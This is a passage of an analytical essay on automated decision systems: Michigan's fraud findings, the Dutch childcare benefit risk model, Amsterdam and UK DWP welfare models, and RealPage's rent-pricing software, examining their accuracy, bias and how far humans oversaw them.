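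The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went on to review other cases, including about 28,000 findings from 2013 to 2015 described in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had so far reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed in 2017. When the whole review ended that summer, the agency had found errors in about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% of some 22,600 that involved staff. The better-known figure of 93% therefore describes an earlier batch of automated cases.

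The error rate was about half as high in the cases staff decided, but those cases differed from the ones the software decided, so the gap doesn't measure what staff contributed. Suppose the software decided the cases of people who never answered the questionnaire, while staff mostly decided those of people who did. If 85% of the first group and 44% of the second were innocent, and everyone was found guilty, the error rates would be the same as those observed, even though staff had caught no errors. The comparison could also understate the staff's contribution if they received the more confusing cases. To measure that contribution, the agency would have had to assign flagged cases at random, as the car lender did with loan applications.

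The agency withdrew 44% of the findings in cases where staff were involved, which is bad even without a comparison. An employee has little to judge except the mismatch when the software has already labelled the file as fraud and the claimant has not replied.

In a reversal, the reviewers rejected the finding of fraud, which was the basis for the penalty. Some claimants had still been overpaid because of an honest mistake by them or their employer, and might have had to repay the excess.

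### Counting accusations as successes

An agency that doesn't measure accuracy can still produce figures that look like success. Automation let Michigan issue more findings of fraud, demand more money and use less staff time on each case. These figures took the place of a comparison with human accuracy, but false accusations make all three look better.

In the following invented example, an agency handles the same pool of mismatches under two systems and demands $5,000, including the penalty, for each finding.

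| | Investigators | Automatic findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of fraud | 660 | 5,000 |
| Findings that are correct | 600 | 350 |
| Precision | 91% | 7% |
| Money demanded | $3.3 million | $25 million |

The software catches fewer real frauds than the investigators, but it produces more than seven times as many findings, and the agency demands more than seven times as much money. Even if only one accused person in five paid, the agency would collect $5 million, more than the investigators could have collected in total. Recoveries also include money from innocent people who pay because they missed the deadline to appeal.

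Congressman Sander Levin asked for an audit of the state fund that received the penalties and a review of every automated finding. There had been earlier warning signs. FOX 17 (2016) reported a state audit that found the backlog of appeals had risen to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud. People who appeal are not a random sample, so that figure doesn't give the agency's overall error rate, but it was a good reason to measure that rate.

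Years later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still citing recoveries as evidence of success. Its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) highlighted more than $90 million recovered, along with charges against 162 people and 90 convictions. The convictions are much better evidence, because prosecutors had to prove those cases in court or obtain a guilty plea. The recovery total would be as good only if the agency also reported how much of that money it later had to return.

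### The lawsuits and the settlement

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the changes it had made since then, according to its announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

In a separate class action seeking money, Grant Bauserman and two other claimants argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning a fair chance to answer the accusation first. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled on the deadline for such claims, and the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that this reduced the number of people who could be paid. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court let the remaining claims proceed. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional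 Violations by Unemployment Agency*, the ruling means that people can usually sue the state for damages when its officers violate their rights under the Michigan constitution.

The state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees, in a settlement the Court of Claims approved in late January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). To qualify, a person needed an automated finding from between October 2013 and August 2015, and the agency had to have started collecting on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023). Someone whose wages the agency first took in February 2015 did not qualify, so the size of the settlement is a poor guide to how many people the system harmed.

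### The Dutch model and the staff who checked its cases

Around 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority. The benefits office, Toeslagen, pays parents during the year based on what they report and settles the final amount afterwards, so a parent whose income or childcare hours change may have to repay some of the money even if she has done nothing wrong.

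The Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains the office's risk classification model. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored each pending decision on childcare or rent benefits every month, on a scale from 0 to 1. Staff had trained it on thousands of applications that colleagues had found to be correct or incorrect. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

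The office sent employees as many of the highest-scoring cases as they could handle, so it checked fewer cases in months when staff time was short. Because staffing set the threshold, nobody had to decide how likely an error should be before the office delayed a family's money. New applicants could wait several months for a first payment, while existing claimants kept receiving the old amount without the increase they had asked for.

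The employees who checked a case saw neither its score nor why it had been selected. This removed one source of bias, deference to the score, but it also meant they couldn't tell a parent what looked wrong. If the model had picked a family because of the distance between home and nursery, an employee might ask for contracts, invoices and proof of working hours and never mention the distance. Employees also couldn't report that the model's reason had an innocent explanation. When the ministry later piloted a replacement, it told staff why each case had been selected and had them explain this to the applicant.

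### How a small error became a large debt

In a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (December 2021), the ministry stressed that employees always made the decision about a benefit. On the steps of delegation, the model's output automatically triggered a check, and a person decided the result. (Whether European law would call the whole process automated is a separate question, which recent rulings on credit scores have made harder.)

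The employees applied the law very strictly until October 2019. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a parent could not show she had paid her full share, an employee could treat the entire claim as unjustified. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000.

The size of such a debt could then count against her. When parents asked for a repayment plan they could afford, officials considered whether "intent or gross negligence" had caused the debt. The ministry admits that officials often applied this label with too little evidence, or too readily once the debt passed a certain amount. A strict rule could thus turn a €200 gap into a large debt, which officials could then treat as a sign of dishonesty. Parents with the label could lose the affordable plan and fall below the subsistence level.

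The later *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* covers 26,054 childcare benefit checks that followed selection by the model from 2014 to 2019. Employees stopped the benefit in 39% of them, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%.

Of the selected cases, 63% led to a cut. A manager who called that the model's precision could be counting parents who had missed a letter along with parents who had invented a childminder. Employees sent 18,306 letters asking for evidence and received none in 43% of those cases. In about two-thirds of the cases where they stopped a benefit, they had asked for evidence and never sent a reminder.

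These results also went back into the model as examples of correct and incorrect applications. Suppose that, of 100 selected parents, 40 have made real mistakes and another 20 are entitled to the money but don't answer the letter. The office records 60 incorrect applications, and the next version of the model is trained to select parents who resemble all 60, including those who only failed to answer the letter. If it succeeds, the recorded hit rate rises further.

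Staff also checked some applications chosen at random, so the office could have run a fairer test. It could have compared how often those applications and the ones the model selected contained errors, ideally with a stricter definition of an error than a missing reply. The ministry lists interim evaluations of the model's technical operation, its yields and how staff handled cases, but concedes that nobody reflected enough on the model's purpose and its output as a whole. Later welfare pilots in Amsterdam compared a model with existing practice.

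### Separating the model from the law

In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges had all contributed to an injustice against parents. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. Most of the damage came from what officials did after selecting a family, rather than from the algorithm.

A later government comparison found no sign that employees treated cases from the model more harshly than cases they checked for other reasons. The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined some families if the office had picked the same number by lot, but the model changed which families faced it. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the roughly 79,000 people whom employees checked after the model selected them were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without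 Dutch nationality. Low earners receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but they are also the least able to cope with a delayed payment.

Of the 20,022 childcare applicants in the data analysis, 4,451 (22%) had since been recognised as victims of the affair, some of them provisionally. That share is high, but it doesn't prove that the model's selection caused the harm in each case. Tens of thousands of parents have been recognised in total, so most victims must have come under suspicion in another way or before 2014. Some were customers of a childcare provider under investigation. Others were on a watch list, so every change they made went to an employee.

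Even those other routes sometimes used the model's scores. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that fraud investigations into groups of parents had not used the model, and corrected this four months later. PwC accountants then traced where the scores had been used. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) reports that the scores had helped to start a handful of fraud cases. In one, officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. The benefits office also put forward 56 addresses for joint inspections with other agencies solely because of a risk score.

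These numbers are small compared with the whole affair, though they may be incomplete because the office kept no record of some internal requests for scores. They still show how the meaning of a score changed. The model's designers had fitted it to errors, including innocent ones, but fraud investigators used its scores as a reason to suspect people of dishonesty.

### Nationality as an indicator

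One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials added it partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Their expectations thus became part of the model, although the input's weight came from the statistical fit.

That weight fell over the years as more correct applications from people who were not Dutch entered the model. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. A second indicator measured how long someone had held a citizen service number, which gave a clue to whether they were born abroad. The ministry drew attention to this second indicator only in 2022.

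The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for several violations, including the use of nationality in the childcare model. It had judged that using nationality was discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive methods were available. Nationality's predictive value would not have been a sufficient defence.

News reports often confused this with a separate violation. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the authorities still held second nationalities for 1.4 million people in 2018 and that this affected their chances of receiving benefits. Keeping those records was unlawful, but the model's indicator gave Dutch citizens with a second passport the same value as other Dutch citizens. It raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality.

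### Do officials follow an algorithm more readily?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow algorithms too readily. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

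The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the childcare scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group of civil servants from before the scandal, so it can't show whether officials had changed or had always differed from the public.

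The design tests whether an algorithm has more influence than an expert. If people follow both too readily, the measured difference in influence will still be zero. The results are therefore good evidence that officials don't defer more to algorithms than to experts, but weaker evidence that they weigh advice well.

They also don't apply easily to either benefit system. In Michigan, no official was involved in the automated findings to trust or doubt them, and Dutch employees never saw the score. The selective pattern better fits an earlier stage, when officials chose nationality as an indicator because it agreed with their experience.

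*‘Just like I thought’*, a related experiment with Dutch police officers, tested a mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Officers like these would catch some bad recommendations, but mainly the ones that surprised them. If a benefits office showed its staff the scores, they would be least likely to question a wrong flag on the kind of family they already suspected.

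## Welfare checks in Amsterdam and the United Kingdom: models tested against existing practice

Amsterdam and the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have both used models to choose which welfare applications staff should check. Both also measured how well their models worked, which Michigan and the Dutch benefits office are not known to have done. Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot in 2023. DWP kept its model, partly because staff who checked the flagged applications found fraud about three times as often as they would have in a random sample.

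### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

The childcare affair had damaged the reputation of Dutch welfare algorithms. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to make its welfare system more efficient without secrecy, bias or a hunt for supposed fraudsters.

Amsterdam described the model in a public register of algorithms. The city trained it on historical data. The model used 15 data points about each application for social assistance to label it "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee of the enforcement department checked the result.

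*Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary piece from The Digital Speaker, identifies Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Staff can see how much each input raised or lowered a score, which helps explain why the model flagged somebody, but the flag can still be wrong.

In tests before the launch, the model treated some groups unfairly. According to The Digital Speaker, these were at first migrants and men. In response, the city reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others.

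Suppose the old files hold 100 applications from migrants, 60 of them marked as problems, and 100 from Dutch nationals, 40 of them marked as problems. A model fitted to these files will tend to give migrants higher risk scores, even if the gap arose only because investigators had looked harder at migrants. In a common form of reweighting, each problem file from a migrant counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a file, and each clean one as 50/40, or 1.25. The two weights are swapped for Dutch nationals. Problems then make up half of each group's weighted total, so inputs that mainly separate one group from the other are less useful for predicting problems.

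Reweighting is right if the gap came from biased investigations, but it makes the model less accurate if the gap was real. Either way, it balances only the old files, and new applicants may differ from them.

From April to July 2023, Amsterdam tried Smart Check on live applications. The city had said it would then judge whether the new way of working was better for its citizens, a broader test than accuracy. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw later obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. According to an account of their investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city found that the system was still not fair and effective. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the fund's project summary says the city scrapped the system because of them.

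If The Digital Speaker is right that the later bias was against women and Dutch nationals, the bias had changed direction since the first tests. Overcorrection could explain the change, as could chance in a pilot that lasted a few months.

Stopping was reasonable, because a city that already has caseworkers gains little from a model that is neither fairer nor more effective. But the model's failure doesn't show that the caseworkers choose fairly. To test that, the city would need to have the caseworkers and the model select independently from the same applications. Investigators would then check every selected application and a random sample of the rest, without knowing how each had been chosen. Without the random sample, the city would learn how often each one's selections were right, but nothing about the problems both had missed.

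### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes or out of work. New claimants who can't cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, explains that the department used to make all claimants attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Since May 2022 a model has estimated the probability that each request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, the software pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker, who approves or refuses it after looking at the evidence. DWP pays most other requests the same day, unless another fraud check stops them.

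The caseworker sees no score and isn't told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the body that audits government spending, lists both measures as protections against human bias.

### Three times better than chance

The main evidence for the model comes from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment that DWP published in July 2025. Caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in requests the model referred as in a random sample.

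DWP built the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, a simple comparison could give a ratio of at most 2, not 2.9. For example, if caseworkers refuse 20% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, they refuse 10% of the sample, and the ratio is 2. Any refusals among the low-risk requests would lower it. DWP must therefore have weighted the sample to resemble all requests, or drawn the same fraction from each group. Both methods would be sound, but it is unclear from the assessment which one DWP used.

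The ratio doesn't give the model's precision, which also depends on how common fraud is. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, at most 7.5% of the money paid. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, precision would be about 22% (2.9 × 7.5%), and nearly four in five flagged requests would be honest. This calculation is rough because DWP's estimate covers advances it had already paid and includes innocent mistakes.

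DWP's test counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused to pay. As with the Dutch benefit checks, this records an official's decision, which may be wrong. But the caseworkers didn't know which requests the model had flagged, so they couldn't have refused a request just because the model flagged it.

A threefold advantage can still save little money. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £4.4 million over three years. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department put the number of refused requests at around 7,000, so each refusal saved just over £600 on average. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model scores almost a million requests a year, which would mean caseworkers refuse about one in 400 of them after a referral from the model.

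DWP can't separate the model's costs from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody can say whether the model has paid for itself. In its letter, the department argued that its wider improvements to fraud controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud. It also says the model helped cut the problem by more than half. That may be true, since fraudsters who expect a check may not apply, but the 2.9 figure doesn't measure deterrence.

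### One thousand reviews

The value of beating random selection depends on how staff would otherwise choose cases. Suppose an office can review 1,000 claims a month and one claim in ten contains an error. The rates in the table are invented, except for the model's ratio of 2.9.

| Who or what selects the claims | Reviews that find an error | Reviews that find none |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 100 | 900 |
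| Model | 290 | 710 |
| Caseworkers, if they choose poorly | 200 | 800 |
| Caseworkers, if they choose well | 350 | 650 |

There is a good reason to let a model order the queue if the office has been taking claims in an order unrelated to risk. The same staff would find 190 more errors, and 190 fewer people would go through a pointless review.

If caseworkers have been choosing the claims, the same result can't show whether the model should replace them. Switching to the model would uncover 90 more errors if they choose poorly and 60 fewer if they choose well. The office could learn which is true only by measuring how many errors its caseworkers find, but DWP's assessment compares the model only with a random sample.

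DWP could fairly answer that the model isn't replacing anyone, since the department's transparency record describes the other fraud controls as complementary to it. If so, the model doesn't have to beat them, but it does have to find fraud they would miss. If another check would have stopped 200 of the 290 errors anyway, the model stops only 90 more. A random sample can show that overlap only if the department also records which of the frauds its other controls would have caught.

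### Who has to wait

DWP carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024 but didn't publish it at first, arguing that publishing the results would help fraudsters. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that this analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked for the results in January 2025 and got a private briefing that June. DWP published its assessment in July.

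It compares how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often caseworkers then refused payment. DWP published only ratios between groups, so the counts below are illustrative. They assume that each comparison group makes 10,000 requests, of which the model flags 100 and caseworkers refuse 20, and apply DWP's ratios to 10,000 requests from each of the other groups.

| Group (compared with) | Flagged | Refused | Flagged but approved |
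|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Aged 16–24 (aged 35–44) | 167 | 40 | 127 |
| Aged 55–65 (aged 35–44) | 280 | 32 | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 227 | 44 | 183 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 83 | 4 | 79 |
| Reported an illness (no illness) | 37 | 4 | 33 |

People aged 55 to 65 fare worst among the groups shown. The model flags them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its flags on them are little more than half as likely to be correct. In the example, three times as many of them wait for a payment they are entitled to. The ratio for people over 65 is far higher, at 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, and DWP warns against relying on it.

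The model's flags are about as likely to be right for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so by that measure it treats them equally. But non-UK nationals who ask for an advance are more than twice as likely to face an unnecessary check. DWP accepted that the results for nationality and older claimants needed attention and said it would retrain the model.

DWP was less concerned about couples. It calls their result "good" because the model flagged them less often than single people and caseworkers also refused them less often, so both ratios moved in the same direction. But the two ratios differ greatly in size. Couples' requests are flagged 0.83 times as often as single people's, and those flags are right only 0.24 times as often. In the example, as many couples as single claimants have to wait, though caseworkers refuse only a fifth as many couples. A department that wanted to spare honest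 claimants would look into this result too.

Leaving a characteristic out of the inputs doesn't prevent a disparity. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for citizens' rights, examined confidential information from DWP and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Other details of a claim can correlate with nationality, which would explain why the model still flags foreigners more often. DWP also couldn't test for race, religion or most other characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions.

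### Reviews of people already on benefit

DWP checks existing Universal Credit claims through a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, which started with seven agents in February 2022 and had about 6,000 by 2024–25. The department uses simple rules to select most of the claims it reviews, and draws some at random to catch new kinds of error.

By March 2025, agents had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found an error in 243,600 of them, or 21%, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). These errors include underpayments, so the figure is not a rate of fraud. The yearly error rate fell from 32% to 24% and then to 20% as the programme grew. Some decline is expected when agents review the riskiest claims first.

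It is harder to explain why the rate was below the average. When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its annual fraud statistics, it found errors in 24%, so the department's rules for choosing claims appear to have done worse than random selection.

DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare because the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. Out of 1,000 reviews, random selection would find 240 errors and the rules would find 200, so the rules would save more money if their average error were more than 1.2 times as large. That seems quite likely, given that the random exercise counts errors as small as 10p. But 800 people would still go through a review that found nothing wrong, compared with 760 under random selection.

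The programme seems to be worth its cost of about £358 million over three years. DWP estimates savings of £581 million by March 2025, or £1,168 million including future overpayments prevented. Those totals don't show whether the selection rules help, because reviewing random claims would save money too. DWP already reviews some claims at random within the programme, so it could compare the average saving from those reviews with that from targeted reviews.

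### A model to choose the reviews

In 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for these reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said existing safeguards and equality standards would apply. She also said the department would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected.

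The model should be compared with the rules that choose claims now. If those rules also beat random selection, showing that the model does is no reason to switch. DWP could divide the next batch of reviews at random between the model, the rules and random selection, using the same definition of an error for all three. It should count both the money saved and the people reviewed whose claims had no error, since a model can improve one while making the other worse.

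Claimants could gain from a better model. If it raised the share of reviews that find an error from 20% to 30%, 100 fewer people in every 1,000 reviewed would go through the process needlessly. That benefit depends on the department not using the higher yield to justify more reviews.

Critics doubt that the model will be fair. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, pointed to earlier DWP tools that had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures for the advances model support the concern about age and nationality, but the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others. Reporting an illness isn't the same as having a disability in law, however, so this doesn't settle the concern about disabled claimants.

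### What it means that staff always decide

DWP's main reply to such concerns is that a member of staff makes every decision about payment. This is an important difference from Michigan, where software could issue a finding of fraud by itself. DWP staff can recognise that an odd-looking claim is correct, and claimants can appeal against staff decisions.

But the software selects claims for review, and a review has consequences before anyone makes a decision. A claimant has two weeks to supply the evidence that an agent asks for, then answers questions by phone. If she misses the deadline, DWP may suspend her payments. An entitled claimant whom the software selects can therefore lose income because she was ill or couldn't find a document. In 2024–25 about 736,000 reviews ended without finding an error.

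One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence put him under serious "psychological strain", which the lack of explanation made worse. A single account can't show how common this is. To limit the harm, DWP agents can send reminders, phone vulnerable claimants before asking for evidence, and pause a review if someone is in hospital. Reviews also benefit some people by correcting underpayments.

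The delay is usually shorter for advances. Among flagged requests that caseworkers approved, the median delay was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. Even a day matters to someone who needs the money to pay a bill. The median also shows little about the longest waits, and it excludes honest people whom caseworkers wrongly refused.

Official answers can obscure this stage. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals officials had upheld. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no numbers; the reply is published under UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This is consistent with the advances model if a caseworker's check doesn't count as a fraud investigation, but the payment still stops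 during that check.

It is less clear whether reviewers treat a case differently when they know that a model flagged it. The advances model avoids this problem because reviewers can't see the source of each referral. The assurances about the new test reported by IBTimes UK cover who makes the decision, but not what the agent knows about how the claim was selected. The experiments described earlier don't settle the question, because a score changed what card fraud analysts did, but Dutch civil servants gave an algorithm no more weight than an expert.

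Hiding the flag has the same drawback as in the Dutch benefit checks, since an agent who doesn't know what looked wrong can't ask about it directly. DWP could test the effect of hiding it by telling a random half of its agents why the model picked each claim. It could then compare how much evidence the two halves asked for, how often they suspended payments, and how many of their findings a second reviewer upheld without seeing the flag.

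## Apartment rents: how RealPage raised acceptance of its price recommendations

DWP hides its model's flags from caseworkers so that the flags can't sway them. RealPage, a Texas company that sells pricing software to landlords, showed its recommendations to building managers every morning and asked for a written reason whenever they disagreed. The US government says RealPage designed this routine to make landlords accept more of the recommendations. Landlords used the company's two main products, YieldStar and the newer AI Revenue Management (AIRM), in buildings with about 3 million apartments.

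Most of the detail comes from *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an amended antitrust complaint that the Department of Justice and ten states filed against RealPage and six landlords in January 2025. It quotes RealPage's documents at length, but government lawyers chose the quotations, and the company settled with the department before a trial could test them.

### A new rent every morning

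The software set prices by floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building, such as all its one-bedroom units. Each night it forecast how many apartments in the group would fall vacant and how many people would apply. It also estimated a demand curve, which shows how many leases renters would sign at each rent.

Suppose a building needs to rent out six one-bedroom apartments next month. The software predicts eight leases at $1,950, six at $2,020 and five at $2,060, so it recommends $2,020. A manager who charged $2,000 would fill the same six apartments but give up $20 a month on each.

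The software then compared the rent with those in competing buildings nearby. It never recommended a rent below the bottom of their range, though it could recommend one above the top. For these steps it used private data from other landlords, including the rents on their signed leases and the dates when their apartments would become free. A manager could find asking rents on public websites, but not this private data.

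Once the manager had entered a rent for the floor plan, the software calculated a price for each apartment, start date and lease length. If many leases were already due to end in twelve months, it set a higher rent for a twelve-month lease than for an eleven- or thirteen-month one, so that fewer apartments would come back on the market at the same time.

### Selling the software on revenue

The landlord Greystar promised clients in a flyer that AIRM would outperform the market by 2% to 7% a year. A senior manager at RealPage wrote that YieldStar's lease data had helped win over a suspicious finance chief by letting his company achieve what its own people couldn't. In sales material, RealPage criticised manual pricing for biased data, mistakes and inefficiency.

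Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. This choice affects which price looks best, because a higher rent can bring in more revenue while leaving more apartments empty. If a landlord rents out 96 of 100 apartments at $2,000 a month, it collects $192,000. If it rents out 93 at $2,100, it collects $195,300, or 1.7% more.

The software favoured revenue over occupancy. When it predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target, a feature called revenue protection lowered the target instead of cutting rents. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty apartments in the busy season complained that the model must be broken because it wasn't lowering rents much. RealPage replied that the building would earn more by letting fewer apartments at higher rents.

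Another rule, the governor, treated increases and cuts differently. If the model calculated that a new price would bring in more revenue than the day before, the software recommended that price. If even the best available price would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average instead. Recommendations were therefore not always the model's best estimate, and even strong evidence that the model predicted demand well would not have shown that landlords should accept prices these rules had changed.

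### How good was the evidence?

The 2% to 7% figure is a sales claim, and the complaint doesn't explain how RealPage calculated it. RealPage could have tested it by letting the software price a random half of a landlord's buildings while managers priced the rest, similar to how the car lender tested its underwriting software. Without random assignment, any difference may arise because landlords who buy expensive pricing software are better run than their neighbours.

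The comparison with managers is also uneven. In the bankruptcy experiment, the loan officers and the model worked from the same five ratios, but RealPage's software had competing landlords' signed rents, which the managers didn't have. If the software set more profitable prices, the reason may have been better information, and a manager with the same data might have done as well. The government argues that the software raised revenue partly by weakening competition between landlords, which no manager working independently could do.

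Comparing users with the market also understates the software's effect if it leads other landlords to raise their rents. Suppose every building in a district would charge $2,000 without the software. Landlords who use it charge $2,120, and the others see rents rising and charge $2,060. The users' rents are then 2.9% higher than the others', although the software has raised users' rents by 6%. One landlord told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25% in the eleven months after adopting YieldStar and had led its competitors to raise theirs too. This is one customer's account, without a year or city, so readers can't tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

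Landlords believed in the gain. A RealPage employee wrote that several large ones preferred AIRM even when a rival offered its own product free. A program that recalculates demand every night may well price more profitably than a busy manager, given how well statistical rules have done against people elsewhere. But we can't tell from this evidence how large the advantage was, or how much of it came from better predictions.

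### Quick to accept, slow to refuse

Landlords asked managers to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. For each floor plan, a manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but they had to reject them one by one and give a written business reason each time. Keeping the previous day's rent also required a reason, so it took more work than accepting a recommended change.

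Suppose a manager handles 12 floor plans and doubts five of the new prices. She can accept all 12 in a few seconds. If she needs three minutes to write a reason for each price she doubts, disputing all five takes 15 minutes, perhaps while prospective tenants wait. One landlord complained to RealPage about the design, saying it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

A building manager's written reasons for rejecting a recommended rent went to a RealPage employee called a pricing adviser, or to a manager at the landlord whom RealPage had trained and certified. If the adviser disagreed, for example because she wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising, he took the dispute to the regional manager, who was usually her boss. So besides writing out her reasons, she had to consider how often she wanted her boss to hear that she had disagreed with the software.

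RealPage told managers that preferring another price wasn't a good enough reason to reject a recommendation. They had to name something the model couldn't take into account, such as nearby building work or renovations on the premises. This is a sensible rule for improving a forecast.

But a manager may also reject a price because she has a different aim. She may want a full building when the software is set to maximise revenue. The software already has the number of empty apartments, so she has no new fact to report, and under RealPage's rule her objection counts only as a preference. Yet the choice between a fuller building and a higher income is the landlord's to make, and prediction cannot settle it.

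The written reasons could have served as the record of exceptions that Meehl wanted. The complaint describes advisers reviewing a manager's reasons before the price took effect, but it doesn't mention anyone later comparing the apartments she repriced with those where she followed the software.

### Letting the software accept its own prices

Both products also had an auto-accept feature, which applied a recommendation without a manager's approval if the change was small enough. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, but a landlord could change them or turn the feature off. In the terms used for loans, auto-accept is automatic execution within limits, while the morning review is close to a default that needs a written reason to override.

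These limits control how fast a rent can change without a person's approval, but not how far it can move over time. If every recommendation reached the limit, a rent of $2,000 would rise to $2,060 on the first day and about $2,122 on the second, then stop at $2,160 for the week. After four such weeks it would be about $2,720. Few rents are likely to climb like that, but repeated automatic increases can add up to far more than the 3% allowed in a day.

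A landlord could also choose partial auto-accept, which automatically applied as much of a recommended change as the landlord's daily limit allowed. If the limit was 4% and the software recommended a rise of 5%, the rent went up by 4%.

Narrow limits make sense because a half-percent change on a $2,000 apartment is $10 a month, and a landlord with thousands of apartments can reasonably decide not to spend a manager's time on it. But in its training material, RealPage described building enough trust over time that clients would let auto-accept run with very wide limits, which it explained as accepting all recommendations.

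RealPage also told advisers to persuade landlords who didn't want auto-accept to switch it on with limits of 0%, a setting at which it would never accept a change. The next conversation would then be about whether to widen the limits, rather than whether to use auto-accept at all. If a client resisted wider limits, RealPage taught advisers to hold what it called an "accountability conversation".

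A lender or landlord can be prudent in expanding automation step by step if it checks the results at each step. The car lender was running a randomised trial when it expanded automation. In the passages that the Department of Justice quotes, RealPage's advisers were to widen the limits once the client trusted the software enough. Those passages don't mention any test that the prices had to pass first.

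### Why the seller wanted acceptance

RealPage had to show clients that its expensive pricing software, AIRM, raised their revenue. One prospective client asked why it cost three times as much as a competitor's. A rejected recommendation can't raise revenue, so a landlord who often overrode the software might see little benefit and cancel.

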